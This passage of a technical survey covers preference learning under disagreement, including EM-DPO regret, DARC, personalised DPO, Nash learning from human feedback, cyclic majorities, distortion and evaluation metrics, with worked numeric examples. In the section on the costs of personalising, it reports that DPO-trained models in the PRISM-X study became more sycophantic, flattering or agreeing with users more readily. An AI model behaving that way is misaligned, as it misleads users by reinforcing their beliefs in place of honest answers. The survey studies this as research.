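Min-max regret is easy to combine with EM-DPO because each group's regret can be computed from the implicit rewards of that group's policy, and the hard-to-compute Z(x) term cancels. Chidambaram and colleagues train a single policy on the original data and give more weight to annotators from groups with high regret. The largest regret for any group was 1.73 on the survey data, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO, and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 4.14. Regret is measured against EM-DPO's own policies, so mistakes in sorting the annotators into groups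 would not be visible in these figures.

### Choosing a cautious response

A developer can also leave the policy alone and deal with disagreement when selecting a response. In Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, the model writes several candidates, and each candidate gets a set of satisfaction scores, ideally from several people. The usual practice is to select the candidate with the highest average. DARC instead uses an *entropic value*, which penalises low scores:

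V = −(1/a) · log(average of exp(−a · score))

The developer sets the parameter a, which controls how cautious the choice is. Suppose four readers give the long summary scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all four give the medium one a 6. The long summary has the higher average, 7 against 6. With a = 0.1, its entropic value is 6.3, so DARC still selects it. With a = 1, that value drops to 2.4, and DARC selects the medium summary. One variant, DARC-τ, excludes candidates whose entropic value is too far below their average. Another, DARC-ε, considers only candidates whose entropic value is close to the best and selects the one whose scores vary least.

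Working products rarely have several human scores for every candidate, so Zou and colleagues instead reword each candidate several times and measure how much a reward model's score varies. This variation had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, and 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement were also in the top 100 by this measure. The method added at most about 3% to response time.

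Human raters gave responses selected by DARC-ε an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for responses selected for the highest average score. On the 20% of prompts where raters disagreed least, DARC-ε won 11% of comparisons, lost 9% and tied the rest. On the 20% where they disagreed most, it won 51% and lost 4%.

But if the estimated averages had been accurate, no other rule could have achieved a higher average rating than picking the response with the highest estimate. Part of DARC's gain must therefore come from avoiding responses with unreliable scores, not from handling differences of taste. The method also can't distinguish readers who disagree with each other from readers who rate inconsistently, and it gives everyone the same compromise. If none of the candidate summaries is acceptable to most readers, DARC can't produce one that is.

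### Adapting to individual users

Personalised DPO (P-DPO), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces a fixed list of types with a numerical profile for each user. The profile is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before the prompt, where the model processes them like extra words. To share information between people, each profile is a weighted mixture of the same small set of components. A user with little data has to learn only the weights. The loss for one recorded choice is

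L = −ω · log σ(g_user) − (1 − ω) · log σ(g_generic)

g_user is the implicit reward gap when the user's own profile precedes the prompt, g_generic is the gap with a generic profile instead, and ω sets the balance between them. The generic profile captures what users have in common, and the model uses it for people it hasn't seen before.

To test P-DPO with the people who had supplied the ratings, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the PRISM dataset, which has about 46 ratings from each of 1,500 people. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk with four models without knowing which was which. These were the original Llama model, a version trained with P-DPO, a version trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings, and a model with a description of the user in its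 prompt.

Participants preferred both DPO-trained models to the other two, but P-DPO was only marginally better than pooled DPO. Forty-six ratings may be too few to detect a larger difference, and participants' tastes may have changed in two years. Pooled DPO can also adapt to users indirectly, because people who ask similar questions may like similar answers. Pooled DPO on feedback from a diverse population provided most of the benefit without storing user profiles.

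P-DPO gives a new user only the generic profile. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) addresses this for a tutoring system that shows two answers to each question, in two of six teaching styles. The system learns a mixture of typical preference profiles from earlier users. It then updates its estimate of a new student's preferences after every choice, much as EM-DPO's first step does for an annotator.

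The students in this benchmark were simulated by a language model, which is a serious limitation. Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4o to simulate each of their participants. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did, but on individual judgements they agreed with the real participants far less than those participants agreed with themselves when asked again. An experiment on personalisation depends on getting those individual judgements right.

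### The costs of personalising

A method that divides people into smaller groups has less data about each group. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores but 0.43 with Elo ratings, a related scoring system from chess. They interpret these correlations as strong evidence that preferences differ. But the large gap between two ways of scoring the same votes suggests that many individual rankings rest on too few votes to be stable, and noise alone would lower both correlations.

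Most users never compare two answers to the same prompt, so their histories lack the pairs that DPO needs. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) trains on single responses and uses other people's data for contrast. It treats that data as unlabelled, not as bad examples, because a response that suits someone else may suit this user too.

These methods raise privacy concerns even without names. EM-DPO needs a record of which choices came from the same annotator, and P-DPO stores a profile that summarises a person's judgements. People seem to care how a system obtains this information. Participants in PRISM-X viewed asking people for their preferences more favourably than inferring them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Personalisation may also affect what people disclose. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day Google DeepMind study of 992 people, most changes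 over time came from repeated use of a model, whether or not it was personalised, but users of personalised models differed in how they sought advice and shared information.

Group labels can turn into stereotypes. In the survey data that Ramesh and colleagues used, each country has a distribution of answers, but their training keeps only the most common answer as the winner. A policy trained this way would give users labelled as Mexican the most common Mexican answer, including the many who disagree with it. Minority views within each group would still be lost.

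Profiles inferred from conversations have a similar problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked people to check the traits a model had inferred from real chat histories. Over half of the doubtful traits were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" inferred from one translation request. When models used such traits to personalise their answers, human judges found the answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although AI judges mostly rated them better.

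A model that fits a user's choices closely may reinforce the user's beliefs, because people tend to reward agreement. Both DPO-trained models in PRISM-X became more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter or agree, and did more to build a relationship with the user. Pooled feedback produced these changes too, so removing individual profiles wouldn't prevent them.

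## Cyclic majorities and training a model to win pairwise contests

A developer who wants one policy for everyone can train it without reward scores. The policy can instead learn to write responses that most people prefer to those of another policy. This goal still makes sense when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can fit.

### A cycle with five readers

Suppose five readers rank the three summaries:

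- two have short ≻ medium ≻ long
- one has medium ≻ long ≻ short
- two have long ≻ short ≻ medium

Four of the five readers prefer the short summary to the medium one, three prefer the medium to the long, and three prefer the long to the short. Whichever summary a policy always writes, a majority would prefer a different one. The table shows the share of readers who prefer each row's summary to each column's.

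| | Short | Medium | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Long | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 0.5 |

The averages are Borda scores for data in which every pair is equally common, and the short summary has the highest. DPO's implicit rewards follow the same order, with 0.27 for short, 0 for long and −0.27 for medium. With β = 0.1 and the toy reference policy, a model trained with DPO would write the short summary 85% of the time, although three readers in five prefer the long one.

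A policy that mixes its responses can avoid losing to anything. Suppose it writes short 20% of the time, medium 20% and long 60%. Counting a contest between identical summaries as half a win, its opponents do as follows:

- always short: 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.5
- always medium: 0.2 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.5
- always long: 0.2 · 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.5

Any other opponent is a mixture of these three, so it also wins exactly half the time. Voting theorists call such an unbeatable distribution a *maximal lottery*. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. Long gets the largest share because it beats short, which beats medium by the widest margin (0.8 to 0.2).

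A policy can be unbeatable in pairwise contests and still please readers less than another policy would. This lottery gives readers their first choice 36% of the time and their last choice 36% of the time. Always writing the short summary would give them their first choice 40% of the time and their last choice 20% of the time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a training method, NLHF. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Averaging over the responses that two policies write gives P(π ≻ π′), the chance that one policy beats the other. NLHF then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

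max over π of (min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′))

This is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Its solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by switching policies. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the solution is a maximal lottery. The result also holds when people are forced to choose, provided that those with no preference choose at random.

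In practice NLHF adds a KL penalty for each player, with a coefficient τ:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π′, π_ref)

The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy there, and it satisfies

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ) / Z(x)

DPO's best policy has the same form, but with a fixed reward in place of P(y ≻ π). Under NLHF, how much training favours a response depends on the responses the policy currently generates. With the toy reference policy and τ = 0.01, the equilibrium for the five readers puts probability 0.21 on short, 0.20 on medium and 0.59 on long, which is close to the lottery. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.51.

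Without a cycle, there may be a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other by majority. A maximal lottery always selects this response, but a Borda ranking may not. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to name a favourite colour. Of five simulated people, three ranked blue ≻ red ≻ green and two ranked red ≻ green ≻ blue. The model trained with RLHF answered red almost every time, because red has the higher Borda score, although most people put blue first. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue. A model trained with a self-play method that approximates the lottery answered blue in both cases. With cyclic preferences, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one of them arbitrarily.

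Unlike Borda scores, the preference probabilities that NLHF uses don't depend on how often each response appears in the data. A preference model trained on limited data will still be less accurate on rare responses.

The equilibrium can jump when the mix of people changes. Short would become the Condorcet winner if one of the readers who rank long first swapped long and short, and its share of the lottery would jump from 0.2 to 1. Munos and colleagues say that the equilibrium changes smoothly, whereas the reward-maximising response can flip, but this is true of their example and not in general.

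### Approximating the equilibrium

A real model has too many possible responses to list, so training has to approach the equilibrium step by step. The simplest method is self-play, in which the policy trains against its current self. With cyclic preferences, the policy can keep cycling through the same strategies. For example, a policy that mostly writes short summaries learns to write long ones, then medium ones to beat those, then short ones again. The average of all the past policies would converge, but storing many copies of a language model takes too much memory.

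Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which repeats two steps:

1. Build an opponent from a geometric average of the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Start from that mixture and raise the probability of each response according to its chance of beating the opponent.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" proves that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium, with a KL distance of at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. At τ = 0.008, the value used for its main results, the bound falls below 1 after about 125,000 steps. The proof assumes a policy that stores a separate probability for every response. When the policy is a language model, it and its opponent each write a response, and the policy's reward is its estimated chance of winning minus one half, less a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

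In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge, the six versions of Nash-MD, which used different opponent mixtures, beat an RLHF policy in 28% to 60% of comparisons. The best one kept the opponent close to the current policy. Pure self-play won 49%, and a policy trained only against the fine-tuned starting model won 15%. The choice of opponent clearly matters, but these figures aren't evidence that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned models and the researchers say they did not try to tune either fully.

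Later algorithms change how the policy is updated. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) is designed to make the current policy converge without averaging over past policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) anchors each update to an earlier version of the policy.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

A preference model that reads two responses together can learn any pattern, but comparing every pair among K responses takes on the order of K² runs of the model. Its answer can also depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds that i beats j are

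a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

If every b equals 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a as the score. Other values can produce a cycle. For example, if (a, b) is (1, 0) for short, (−1, 1.39) for medium and (0, −0.41) for long, the log-odds are 1.39 for short over medium, 0.41 for medium over long and 0.41 for long over short. These match the five readers' votes of 80%, 60% and 60%. Zhang and colleagues prove that longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

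The test of whether GPM can represent cyclic preferences used artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback's criteria, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness and helpfulness over honesty. GPM predicted 100% of the labels correctly, and a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the result confirms that GPM can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

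GPM also did better on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models identify the better of two responses. The average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one. Each test pair has a fixed winner, so the gain may come from a more flexible model rather than from handling cycles.

Results for policies trained with GPM are less encouraging. On AlpacaEval 2, Zhang and colleagues compared GPM with a Bradley–Terry reward model under two training algorithms, two reward-model sizes and three rounds of training. GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the lower length-controlled win rate in 10 of them. Policies trained with GPM wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model.

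Later work extends the model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of a preference that a score can express from the cyclic part.

### How often cycles occur

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people rank responses at random, with all rankings equally likely, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. Real readers often agree that some responses are bad, which makes cycles rarer. A cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if another response beats them all.

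Measurements of cyclic majorities among people are sparse and mostly indirect. In *TasteRoute* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, the majority preferences of three annotators formed a cycle in 7% of the pools they judged. Chance could explain this, because three people who ranked three videos at random would produce a cycle 5.6% of the time, and more often with larger pools. Outside AI, *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 73.6% of 22,309 ranked polls on a free voting website had a Condorcet winner. The other polls could have had ties rather than cycles.

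Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, uses a more sensitive test, checking whether the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, as they must if a single score explains the preferences. For the five readers, they add up to 1.39 + 0.41 + 0.41 ≈ 2.20. Human votes from Chatbot Arena also failed the test, by more than sampling noise would explain.

The Bradley–Terry model can fail to rank the pairwise winner first even without a cyclic majority. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. A wins both its contests, but the model ranks B first because B beats C by so much. NLHF would choose A. Xing shows that uneven attention can produce this pattern even if everyone agrees that A is best, because some differences are easier to notice than others. We can't tell from the votes alone whether people hold unusual preferences or overlooked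 something, and NLHF would treat both as preferences.

Cycles are easier to count in AI judges' preferences, because the judges can compare every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent with any ranking on 4% to 8% of prompts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would give 25%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when the three models were close in quality, and part of the inconsistency came from a bias towards answers in a particular position. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2% for GPT-4o's labels on another dataset. Many cycles in AI feedback therefore look like errors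 that a better judge would not make.

### How much average welfare a method can lose

There is also an argument for NLHF that doesn't depend on cycles. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly each method can serve a population whose members want different things. In its model, each person assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(κ · (u(x) − u(y))), where κ sets how sharply choices follow utility. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best policy that stays equally close to the reference policy to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

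NLHF's distortion is

(κ/2) · (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ))

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee anything better.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Share of the best average utility that NLHF guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 20% |

The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. Suppose κ = 10 and one reader in six values the long summary at 1 and everything else at 0. The other readers value the long summary at 0 and every other response at 0.04. Nearly all of the first group vote for the long summary, and so do 40% of the second, so it wins half its contests. Contests between the other responses are also even. The votes therefore don't distinguish the long summary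 from the rest, although its average utility is about five times as high.

DPO can do worse. Even with no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, DPO's distortion is at least about κ for large κ, and Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of NLHF's. When the policy must stay close to the reference, DPO's distortion can grow exponentially with κ.

This happens when most of the comparisons include a response that the reference policy hardly ever writes. Suppose that response is a long summary. Nearly everyone values it at 1, a medium summary at slightly above 0 and a short one at 0, while a tiny minority values only the short one. Almost all the data on the medium and short summaries comes from comparisons with the long one. The medium summary loses nearly all of these, while the short one wins when a member of the minority votes, so the short one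 can end up with the higher implicit reward. The policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to write the long summary, so it picks the short one, which almost nobody wants. NLHF avoids this because its policy must win at least half the time against every policy within the same distance of the reference policy, including the one with the highest average utility.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that NLHF gives higher average utility than DPO on an ordinary dataset. In the earlier example with three types of reader, NLHF without a penalty would always write the medium summary, which narrowly beats both others. Its average reward would be 1.00, when 1.33 was available. DPO, which barely moved from its reference policy, would do better. Rewards there run from 0 to 4, which corresponds to κ = 4, so NLHF's guarantee allows a loss by a factor of up to 2.07.

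The exponential result also relies on comparison data very different from the reference policy's outputs. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad DPO can be when the two match, as they roughly do when developers train on the model's own responses. NLHF's guarantee assumes that everyone's utilities share a common scale and the same κ, and that training reaches the equilibrium.

### When support for a response lowers its probability

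A voting method should also respond sensibly when votes change. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) compares the two methods on three such requirements, and each method fails at least one.

*Monotonicity* means that moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability. NLHF can violate it. Suppose one of the two readers with long ≻ short ≻ medium had at first ranked long ≻ medium ≻ short. All three majorities would then have been three to two, and the lottery would have given each summary a third. When that reader moves short above medium, short's share of the lottery falls to 0.2, because short's larger win over medium increases long's share. Under NLHF with τ = 0.01 and the toy reference policy, short falls from 0.31 to 0.21. DPO with β = 0.1 responds in the right direction,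 raising short from 0.20 to 0.85.

Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF satisfies monotonicity when τ is at least 1/8, provided every voter supplies a ranking, with or without ties. For arbitrary preferences, the threshold is 3/8. Munos and colleagues tried much smaller values of τ, from 0.005 to 0.02. Raising τ to 1/8 would severely limit training. Because a response's chance of winning lies between 0 and 1, NLHF can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/τ), which is about 3,000 at τ = 1/8. The probabilities of two whole texts often differ by far more.

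*Commutativity* means that training on two sets of preferences in succession gives the same policy in either order. DPO satisfies it in theory, because each set multiplies a response's probability by a fixed factor before rescaling. Under NLHF, the factor depends on the current policy. For example, training on a perfectly balanced cycle doesn't change a policy that writes all three summaries equally often. But if an earlier stage has taught the policy to favour the short summary, the same cycle pushes it towards the long one, which beats the short one. The order of training stages can therefore matter when developers use NLHF in several stages.

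*Involvement* means that adding a voter who ranks a response first never lowers its probability, and adding one who ranks it last never raises it. Both methods can violate this. For DPO, suppose nine readers rank short ≻ medium ≻ long and one ranks them in reverse. Short's implicit reward is 3.27 above long's. If an eleventh reader ranks short ≻ long ≻ medium, that lead shrinks to 3.06. The fitted rewards already strongly favoured short over long, so the new vote for short over long changes little. They also favoured medium over long, so the vote for long over medium raises long's reward.

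With β = 0.1, this cuts the odds of short against long by a factor of eight. If the reference policy favoured long over short by 10¹⁴ to 1 and hardly ever wrote medium, the new reader's support would lower the probability of short from 61% to 16%. Odds this extreme can arise between whole responses. Holliday and colleagues found a real case in which a response had a reference probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, and adding a voter who ranked it first lowered its probability under DPO from 0.87 to 0.27.

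### How often this happens with real rankings

To estimate frequencies, Holliday and colleagues used 1,399 preference profiles from CoVal, a dataset of people's rankings of four responses, with about 17 voters per profile. Three base models supplied the reference probabilities. In most profiles one voter hardly affects the result, so the researchers mainly report rates for profiles that are *sensitive to a single voter*. For monotonicity, a profile is sensitive if some voter can change a response's probability by at least 0.01 by moving that response up or down. For involvement, it is sensitive if removing a voter who ranks a response first or last changes that response's probability by at least 0.01.

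The table gives the range across the three models, counting only violations of at least 0.01.

| Violation | Method | Share of sensitive profiles | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | NLHF, τ = 0.01 | 3.5–6.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Monotonicity | DPO | 0 | 0 |
| Involvement | NLHF, τ = 0.01 | 4.1–10.1% | 0.4–1.1% |
| Involvement | DPO, β = 0.1 | 13.9–19.6% | 1.2–1.7% |
| Commutativity | NLHF, τ = 0.01 | – | at least 18–21% |
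| Commutativity | DPO | – | 0 |

Holliday and colleagues argue that the rates for sensitive profiles matter more, since the overall rate may be low only because one voter seldom affects the outcome. But a developer estimating how many prompts would go wrong needs the overall rate, and by that measure monotonicity and involvement violations are rare. Most are also modest, typically changing probabilities by 0.05 to 0.1. The researchers found no monotonicity violations at τ = 0.05 and above.

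Order dependence is the larger practical problem. It affected about a fifth of all profiles, and in half of those the two orders gave policies at least 0.35 apart in total variation distance, where the maximum is 1. The true rate could be higher, because the experiments covered only some of the ways to split the voters into two groups.

The size of DPO's involvement violations depends on the lopsided reference probabilities. When Holliday and colleagues gave all four responses equal reference probabilities, DPO's violations were negligible, but NLHF's were still large.

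They also checked the predictions by training models, with a separate small set of added weights for each profile. DPO reproduced 65 of the 67 involvement violations that the theory predicted. Nash-MD matched its predictions less closely. In some cases the theory gave nearly all the probability to a popular response that the reference policy almost never wrote, while training favoured a response that was more likely at the start. Large order effects still appeared in at least a third of the cases where the theory predicted them. When the researchers instead used DPO to train one set of added weights on 154 profiles together, the results were further from the theory, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary training on many prompts.

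One rule satisfies all three requirements. It multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its Borda score, and Holliday and colleagues show that a variant of IPO's squared loss would train a policy to follow it. Given the five readers' preferences, that policy would again favour the short summary, even though most of them prefer the long one.

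## How methods for richer preferences are evaluated

A policy trained on vote shares, several criteria or several groups of readers can do well on the usual tests without achieving what its training method was designed for. Developers mostly report two numbers. The *win rate* is how often a judge, usually a single AI model, prefers the policy's responses to those of a fixed opponent. *Reward-model accuracy* is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response that annotators chose. Both are calculated as if each comparison had one right answer.

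Suppose eight out of ten readers rank long summaries first, medium ones second and short ones last, and the other two rank them in reverse. The opponent always writes a medium summary. The old policy writes long and short summaries equally often, and the new one writes a long summary 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time.

| Win rate against the medium summary | Old policy | New policy |
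|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 50% | 90% |
| Smaller group | 50% | 10% |
| Average over all readers | 50% | 74% |
| One judge who shares the larger group's taste | 50% | 90% |

The average rises by 24 points, but the smaller group gets its least favourite summary nine times in ten. The gain could look even larger if measured with a single AI judge, and the verdicts would not show that the groups disagree, because such judges can pick a winner on divisive prompts as readily as on others.

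Accuracy also hides the smaller group's preferences. A reward model that always scores long responses above short ones predicts 80% of these readers' choices, the most any single score can achieve. Its accuracy is 100% against majority labels and zero on the smaller group's choices.

The gap between predicting individuals and predicting a crowd also appears in real data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked people to write and weight criteria for a good answer to each prompt, then scored new responses by the criteria they met. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two responses a little over 60% of the time, but matched the crowd's order on about 75% of pairs. The crowd's order was a Borda count, which averages each response's position in people's rankings, so the test could not reveal a cyclic majority. One of the three responses to each prompt had also been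 rewritten to meet more of the criteria, which may have made the scores more predictive than they would be on ordinary responses.

Win rates also depend on how researchers count ties. In *VISPA* (2026), human annotators compared the paper's method, which is meant to reflect several values in a response, with a rival called Ethos. The paper's method won 55% of comparisons, tied 30% and lost 15%. Its win rate is 55% if only wins count, 70% if a tie counts as half a win, and 79% if ties are left out. GPT-4 called fewer ties than the annotators, so using it as the judge would also change the result.

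### Does the policy learn the ranking?

*Ranking accuracy* directly tests whether a method has learned rankings. It is the share of response pairs in which the policy gives the better response a higher probability. It differs from the accuracy of DPO's implicit rewards, which depend on how far the policy's probability for each response has moved from the reference policy's.

Suppose training changes the toy policy's probabilities for the short, medium and long summaries from 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.42. With β = 0.5, the medium summary's implicit reward is now 0.21 higher than the long one's, so the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly. But the long summary is still more probable, so the policy's probabilities rank the pair incorrectly.

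Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that well-known models of the time ranked many pairs wrongly. They compared each model's ranking accuracy with that of an ideal policy, which fits the vote shares perfectly. If q is the share of people who chose the winner, the ideal policy satisfies

π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · [q / (1 − q)]^(1/β)

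If 60% of people prefer medium to long and β = 0.5, the ratio is 0.6 · 2.25 = 1.35, so the ideal policy ranks the two summaries correctly. With β = 1, the ratio is 0.6 · 1.5 = 0.9, so even perfect training leaves the long summary ahead. The table shows results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several votes per pair. The ideal figures are medians over a range of β.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy adjusted for length | Ideal |
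|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length explains part of the gap, because winners tend to be longer and a longer text usually has a lower total probability. Many of these models also have undocumented training data, so the comparisons may have been unlike anything they had trained on.

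A second experiment avoids that problem by testing a model on its own training pairs. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

DPO can reduce its loss a long way without correcting such an error. Let c be the log of how many times more likely the reference policy is to write the loser than the winner. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(β · c). For the medium and long summaries with β = 0.5, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.57. But if the reference policy favours the loser by 10¹⁴ to 1, as can happen with whole responses, the loss must fall to 0.04 even with β = 0.1. Training can lower the average loss more easily by widening the gap between winner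 and loser in pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

A policy that ranks two responses wrongly may still write well, because it may never produce either one. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They tracked it alongside the win rate on 500 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose early in training, but once the policy had moved far from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was also still falling, so it could not be used to detect the drop in win rate.

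In later training runs by Holliday and colleagues, DPO came closer to its theoretical optimum when each preference profile had its own weights than when many profiles shared them. This suggests that the gap Chen and colleagues found comes partly from interference between prompts that share parameters and from training that stops early, not only from where DPO's optimum lies.

Reward-model accuracy is similarly weakly related to the quality of the trained policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on three benchmarks with how they ranked when used to train a policy or select responses. Its own benchmark did best, with a rank correlation of 0.37 for training with PPO and 0.26 for picking the best of several samples (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The other two benchmarks reached at most 0.14. The reported values are consistent with a comparison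 of only six reward models. If so, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

Longer lists need a metric that gives partial credit for a partly correct order. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues counted a ranking of four responses as correct only if every position matched, which a random order achieves 4% of the time. *Kendall's rank correlation* instead takes the number of pairs in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order, and divides by the total number of pairs. If readers rank medium ≻ short ≻ long and the policy ranks medium ≻ long ≻ short, the result is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Swapping the bottom two responses lowers the correlation as much as swapping the top two, so it suits claims about whole rankings better than claims about finding the best response.

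### Measures for disagreement, criteria and groups

The test for a method meant to represent disagreement is *calibration*, meaning whether its predicted probabilities match vote shares. Suppose 70% of people prefer the medium summary to the short one, and one model predicts 95% while another predicts 65%. Both predict the majority choice correctly, but their squared errors are (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.0625 and (0.65 − 0.70)² = 0.0025.

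This test needs many votes per pair. If the true share is 70%, a perfect prediction still has an average squared error of 0.042 against samples of five votes and 0.008 against samples of 25. With five votes, sampling error could therefore hide most of the difference between two good models. Calibration, like the vote shares themselves, also can't distinguish people who firmly disagree with each other from people who waver.

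When people give ratings, researchers can compare the whole distributions of predicted and human ratings. If half the readers rate a summary 1 and half rate it 5, a model that predicts 3 for everyone has the right average but is wrong by two points for each reader. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) measures the distance between predicted and human distributions. It reports that its model predicts several peaks more often when human ratings are more polarised. However, the test uses HelpSteer2, which has only three to five ratings per response, enough to estimate each human distribution only roughly.

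For conflicting criteria, *hypervolume* measures how much of the range of trade-offs a set of policies covers. With two criteria, it is the area between a chosen minimum point and the policies' scores. Suppose three policies each always write one summary, with helpfulness and honesty scores of (2, 5) for short, (4, 4) for medium and (5, 2) for long, and the minimum point is (1, 1). The area has three strips:

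- helpfulness from 1 to 2, where the best honesty score is 5: 1 · 4 = 4
- helpfulness from 2 to 4, where it is 4: 2 · 3 = 6
- helpfulness from 4 to 5, where it is 2: 1 · 1 = 1

The hypervolume is 11, and without the medium policy it would be 7. Moving the minimum point to (0, 0) changes these figures to 20 and 16, so the medium policy's share of the total falls from 36% to 20% although no policy has changed. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they ask for. A model that gave its most helpful answers to people who asked for honesty, and its most honest answers to people who asked for helpfulness, would score just as well as one that did what they asked.

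Researchers evaluating methods for groups should report the win rate of the worst-served group, which falls from 50% to 10% in the opening example. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), which compares models' predicted survey answers with those of demographic groups, notes that a small average error doesn't rule out a large worst-case error. But when there are many small groups, the worst result looks bad by chance. If a policy wins exactly half the time in each of ten groups, and each group supplies 50 comparisons, the lowest observed win rate will be about 39% on average. Researchers therefore need enough comparisons per group, or a fresh sample from the group that did worst. Results for each user show differences within groups, but each figure is based on even fewer judgements.

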